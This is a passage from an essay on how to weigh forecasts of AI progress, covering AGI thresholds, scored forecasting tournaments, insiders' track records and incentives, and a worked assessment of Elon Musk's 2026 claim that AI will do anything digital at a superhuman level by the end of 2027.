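Some forecasters avoid counting lines of code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which they define as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice openly, so graders would have to infer the answer, but they would all be looking for the same thing.

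Even careful work can set two different thresholds for AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI dates from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its main text defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote on the same page gives the standard as "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. A system could meet the main text's definition years before it met the footnote's.

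If a speaker leaves the threshold for AGI vague, listeners have to supply one, and they should do it before looking at the evidence. Otherwise they'll be tempted to choose whichever threshold gives the answer they expected.

### Narrow abilities

Claims about AI mostly concern a narrow ability within about two years, AGI within about a decade, or effects on jobs and the economy. Insiders have been most accurate about narrow abilities, where the common error in recent years has been to underestimate progress.

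The clearest example comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that have come due. The experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of the Olympiad gold-medal score it achieved in July 2025, nearly four times the superforecasters' 2.3 percent. Across that question and three language-model tests, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent.

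The same people expected too much of climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and carbon capture, but were more accurate only about AI.

Epoch AI scored another survey, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The organisers recruited them mainly through X and an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were probably among the most bullish forecasters.

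| What they forecast | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
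| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the score to 24 percent at around the time of the survey. The $4.7 billion figure was also a little out of date. But Epoch AI calculates that respondents would have forecast only about $19 billion even with a corrected figure and the fastest growth that many of them had in mind.

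Todd found that company leaders erred in the same direction over the 18 months to October 2026, expecting slightly too much. He suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. His own forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's estimates, but it scored 94 percent by September. He also cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. That is a waiting ratio of about 1.1 to 1.4.

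None of this means that a specific short-range claim will probably come true. Fewer than half of the year-ahead forecasts in the State of AI Report have been fully right. People who judge the general pace of AI well can still be wrong about which particular development will come next.

### AGI dates

Nobody can yet score the recent AGI dates, which vary widely. In Taylor's collection for 2025, Sam Altman said AGI would probably arrive before the current American president's term ends in January 2029. Amodei thought it quite likely that systems better than almost all people at almost all tasks would exist within two to three years. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said AGI felt a decade away, and Andrew Ng said it would take decades or longer. In 2026, the median date from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was 2050.

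The people who forecast narrow abilities best don't seem to agree about AGI. In Epoch AI's survey, respondents who expected machines to do every task by 2030 gave higher forecasts for the tests than those who expected it later, but the two groups scored about equally well overall. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the long-term risks. Those views aren't quite the same as AGI dates, but here too, forecasting skill over three years didn't settle a dispute about the next seventy years.

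The reason may be that people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. When Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, Erdil was arguing that it was several decades away. Much of their disagreement was over how well the tests measure progress towards replacing human workers, a question that no test score could settle. An insider's good record on benchmarks is a reason to trust their next benchmark forecast, but only a slight reason to trust their date for AGI over other people's.

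### Jobs and the economy

AI's effect on jobs depends on customers, managers, regulators and courts as well as on what the technology can do, and insiders have no special knowledge of those groups. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss, citing a rise in the number of US radiologists from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 and a continuing shortage.

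The verdict is a fair judgment of Hinton's advice but doesn't quite test his forecast. He predicted that software would do better than radiologists, but the ledger records how many radiologists there are. Software could read scans better than people and still leave radiologists plenty to do, such as talking to other doctors and carrying out procedures. Testing the forecast would require comparing the best software of 2021 with radiologists on a full range of cases. A student who took his advice would still have given up a secure career, whatever the result.

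More recent evidence points the same way. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a report on Meta's abandoned plan to remake itself around AI agents, which would have cut some teams by 60 percent. If a company that builds AI and wants to replace its own staff with it can't easily do so, a hospital or a law firm will probably take longer. Hamel and Zanini's *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) cites a review of the research that year, which concluded that most datasets contain little evidence of economy-wide job losses or falling wages caused by AI. But young people in the most exposed occupations have done worse than expected, so economy-wide averages may hide early effects.

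Todd and most of the forecasters he compared correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. The superforecasters did underestimate how much customers would pay AI companies. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. Even that is very little relative to the world economy. Anyone who hears a date for mass unemployment should therefore first ask when AI will have the necessary ability, then add years for everything that has to happen afterwards.

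### The speaker's earlier dates

Looking up earlier dates helps only if the claims are about the same thing. In September 2026 Altman told an interviewer that he now thought AI might be on a short-term path to superintelligence, which he had not thought a year before. Marcus objects that thirteen months earlier Altman was saying GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. The two remarks are compatible, because a machine could match a PhD in every subject without being a superintelligence. Altman also admitted that he had changed his mind, so a listener can ask what happened in between. When a speaker replaces an old date without mentioning it, listeners may not know to ask.

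Lifland and colleagues go further and publish regular updates. In August 2026 they reported dates only slightly earlier than before and explained what was wrong with their previous method. It relied on the length of the software tasks that AI could complete, but nobody knew what length would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any length would. Forecasters who volunteer such a weakness are easier to trust, though their new method may be no better.

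Skeptics' predictions need the same check. Luu went through those of Ed Zitron, the critic who had called Meta "kind of a dying company" in 2024. In the same talk, Zitron said that big technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, no longer knew how to grow. In 2025, revenue rose 15 percent at Google's parent company and 17 percent at Microsoft. Tsai (2026) reproduces more of Luu's list in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*. Zitron thought that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, was dying and that even $10 billion was an implausible price for it. It sold for $60 billion in 2026. He also said that the AI bubble would burst no later than the second quarter of 2026. Most of his later predictions either can't be falsified or haven't come due.

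Luu also noticed errors about the present. Zitron said in December 2024 that generative AI's products had been "trapped in amber" for over a year, and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. But in 2025 the best score on FrontierMath rose from 24 percent to about 40. Listeners can check claims about the present without waiting years for a date to pass, and someone who gets the present wrong, in either direction, is a poor guide to the future.

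Zitron's record shouldn't count against skeptics in general, since Luu picked him for how often people cite him, not because he is typical. Luu adds that someone with reasonable arguments could have had the same record. He objects to Zitron's reasoning, such as citing an unreliable outside estimate that visits to Facebook had dropped as evidence that Meta was in decline.

### What the speaker can see and stands to gain

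Insiders see models months before the public does. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, a three-person team at OpenAI began working towards the Olympiad result only a few months before the contest. Nobody outside the company could have taken that project into account. But the magazine calls it a long bet, so insiders couldn't be certain it would succeed either.

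Outsiders also had better clues than they might have thought. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, did fairly well on the same problems. Counting the best of four attempts, it solved one problem of medium difficulty and earned substantial partial credit on two easier ones. Epoch AI thinks the gold-medal score came from drawing out an ability that the models of the time already nearly had.

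An insider's private knowledge is therefore most useful for claims about the next few months, because a head of research may know what next spring's model can do. This may be why Todd found that company leaders' predictions were only slightly too early. Private knowledge is much less useful for a date ten years away, because nobody has seen the models that will exist then.

The speaker's incentives also matter. One reader of Todd's 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, objected that it starts with the opinions of chief executives. The reader thought executives almost have to give short timelines for their investors' sake, and compared trusting them to trusting tobacco bosses on the safety of tobacco. The motive is real, but we can't infer the size of the error from it. If executives said whatever suited investors, their short-range claims should have been much further off than Todd found.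 Motive probably matters more for claims that no one can check for years.

Skeptics can profit from their views too. Zitron's newsletter has over 80,000 subscribers, according to Wired, as quoted by Tsai. With insiders and skeptics alike, it helps to ask how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. That likelihood is the false-alarm rate in the calculation about how often insiders say "soon".

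An insider's bets can reveal more about his beliefs than his speeches do. Tamay Besiroglu, another co-founder of Mechanize, bet a mathematician in 2025 that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, at a cost of at most $100,000 per paper. He got odds of 3 to 1 in his favour, which make sense for anyone who puts the chance above 25 percent. The bet therefore shows that he took the idea seriously, but not that he thought it likely.

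### From a date to a range

The simplest way to turn a date into a range is to multiply the predicted wait by the lowest and highest waiting ratios from similar claims. For narrow abilities, Todd's rule gives ratios of 1 to 3. If the head of an AI company said in December 2026 that its models would reach a certain test score in eight months, a listener would expect that score between August 2027 and December 2028. Todd derived the rule from a period of unusually fast progress, so 3 could be too low if progress slows.

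For predictions about jobs and the economy, the later end of the range should be further out, but the record doesn't show how far. If the ledger's headcount is the right measure of Hinton's claim, the ratio was already above 2 by 2026 and is still rising.

AGI claims have the same problem, since the old ones provide only lower bounds, some of them above 4. A listener can instead blend the insider's view with that of a broader group, such as the expert panel. The panel's figures need some care. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, but those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thought this 80 percent likely. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance doesn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s. (This treats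 the medians of many people as one person's opinion, so it is only approximate.)

If the listener gives the insider's view a weight of w and the panel's a weight of 1 − w, the blended chance is

w × (insider's probability) + (1 − w) × (panel's probability).

If an insider gives AGI a 90 percent chance by 2039 and the other estimate is 20 percent, putting a weight of one quarter on the insider gives 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 37.5 percent. Equal weights give 55 percent. The weight is a judgement that should take into account the insider's past dates, knowledge and motives.

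One reason not to give the panel too much weight is that it may underestimate how fast AI is improving. In April and May 2026, its members were asked about the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, which makes these measurements, had already recorded 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Underestimating progress over the next few months doesn't prove that the panel's date of 2050 is too late.

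### Musk's claim about digital work

On 31 August 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that by the end of the next year AI would be able to do "anything digital" at "a superhuman level". He excluded work that requires "shaping atoms". The post was a reply to Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel.

News reports changed the claim within days. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) kept his wording in the headline, but its summary said AI would match or exceed people in nearly all kinds of digital work. That is easier to achieve, because AI would only have to match people and could fall short in some kinds of work. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *明年年底，几乎所有数字工作AI都能干* also has "almost all" in its headline. 凤凰网's *马斯克：明年底AI通吃数字领域工作 人类将无法与AI竞争软件开发* (2026), which covers a speech he gave by video to a G20 meeting on 1 September, makes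 the claim stronger. It reports him predicting that AI will completely replace people in digital jobs, a claim about employment that doesn't appear in his post.

Read literally, Musk's post sets a higher threshold than AGI for everything except physical work. It would be false if the best person still did even one digital task better than AI, such as writing a novel or running a long lawsuit by email. A more generous reading is that AI will outperform most professionals at most tasks in every office occupation. Musk may have meant something like that, but he has often made the stronger claim in similar words, so it's reasonable to score both readings.

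This claim is broad enough to belong with the AGI claims, even though its 16-month deadline resembles one for a narrow ability. Todd's rule therefore doesn't apply to it as a whole, but it might apply to one part. Musk also said that within 12 to 18 months AI would write code as well as Stockfish, a chess program that no person can beat, plays chess. If superhuman coding counts as a narrow ability, the rule gives a range from September 2027 to March 2031.

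His earlier dates are easy to find. The table combines Marcus's and Taylor's quotations with those in Mehta's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026).

| When Musk spoke | What AI would do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Outperform people at everything | About 2030 to 2040 |
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one person | Around the end of 2025 |
| 2025 | Be smarter than any person at anything | The end of 2026, "for sure" |
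| January 2026 | Be smarter than any person | As early as the end of 2026 |
| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | The end of 2027 |
| September 2026 | "Beat all fields" | The end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

Mehta describes these dates as getting closer, while Marcus accuses Musk of quietly moving them back. Each is right about part of the record. Musk's date moved at least five years earlier between 2017 and 2024, and since then it has moved about a year later for each year that passed. Taylor judges the 2024 claim mostly false, and AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed. The claim's ratio was above 1.5 by December 2026. The 2017 range is still open and could turn out to be his best forecast.

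The reasons he gave in 2024 are also worth checking. He said that the computing hardware dedicated to AI was growing tenfold every year, if not every six to nine months. In his speech to the G20 meeting, he put the growth in AI chip output at 40 to 50 percent a year, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes about six years. The figures aren't directly comparable because newer chips are also faster, but that alone can't explain such a large difference. He also predicted that AI chips would be short of at least 15 gigawatts of electricity in 2027. A shortage that large would be a reason to expect delay, but he attached no condition to his date.

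By June 2026, SpaceX had acquired Musk's AI company xAI, gone public and acquired Cursor, according to Tsai's blog. Musk can presumably see unreleased models and how programmers use them, so his opinion on coding is worth more than his opinion on law or design. But because of the same deals, he also gains if investors believe AI will soon write all software. Marcus says he offered both times to bet Musk a million dollars and got no answer. Musk's silence is weak evidence, since a million dollars means little to him and he may ignore all such offers.

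Other people's forecasts help show how much would have to change. In 2025 Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said that AI would probably do any job on the other side of a screen "better, faster, and cheaper" by 2026, and with less than a month of that year left it plainly could not. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected the length of the software tasks that AI can complete to double about every 170 days. In May 2026 METR measured that length at 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, at 80 percent success. If Greenblatt's rate also holds at that success level, the length would reach about 36 hours by the end of 2027, or about 8 hours starting from the 70 minutes that Huxiu gives for GPT-6 Astra. By either estimate, AI would still fail one time in five on software tasks that take an expert between a day and a week. That would be extraordinary progress but not superhuman performance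 at everything digital, though progress could speed up.

On the generous reading, suppose Musk's word amounts to a 90 percent chance by the end of 2027 and the expert panel would say 3 percent. The 3 percent is a guess, because the panel's earliest published figure is for 2039. A listener who gives Musk a weight of 0.1, because of his record and his interest in the outcome, gets about 12 percent. A listener who gives him 0.3, because he knows things the panel doesn't and the panel has been too slow, gets 29 percent. The literal claim must be less likely than the generous reading, since a machine superhuman at everything digital would also pass the easier test. A few percent seems about right for the literal claim.

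The generous version could come true at the end of 2027. If Musk is as far off as the project founders of the 2000s, whose ratios for their own designs were mostly above 3.5, it will come true after April 2031. The panel's dates are a reason to leave the later end of the range open well beyond that.
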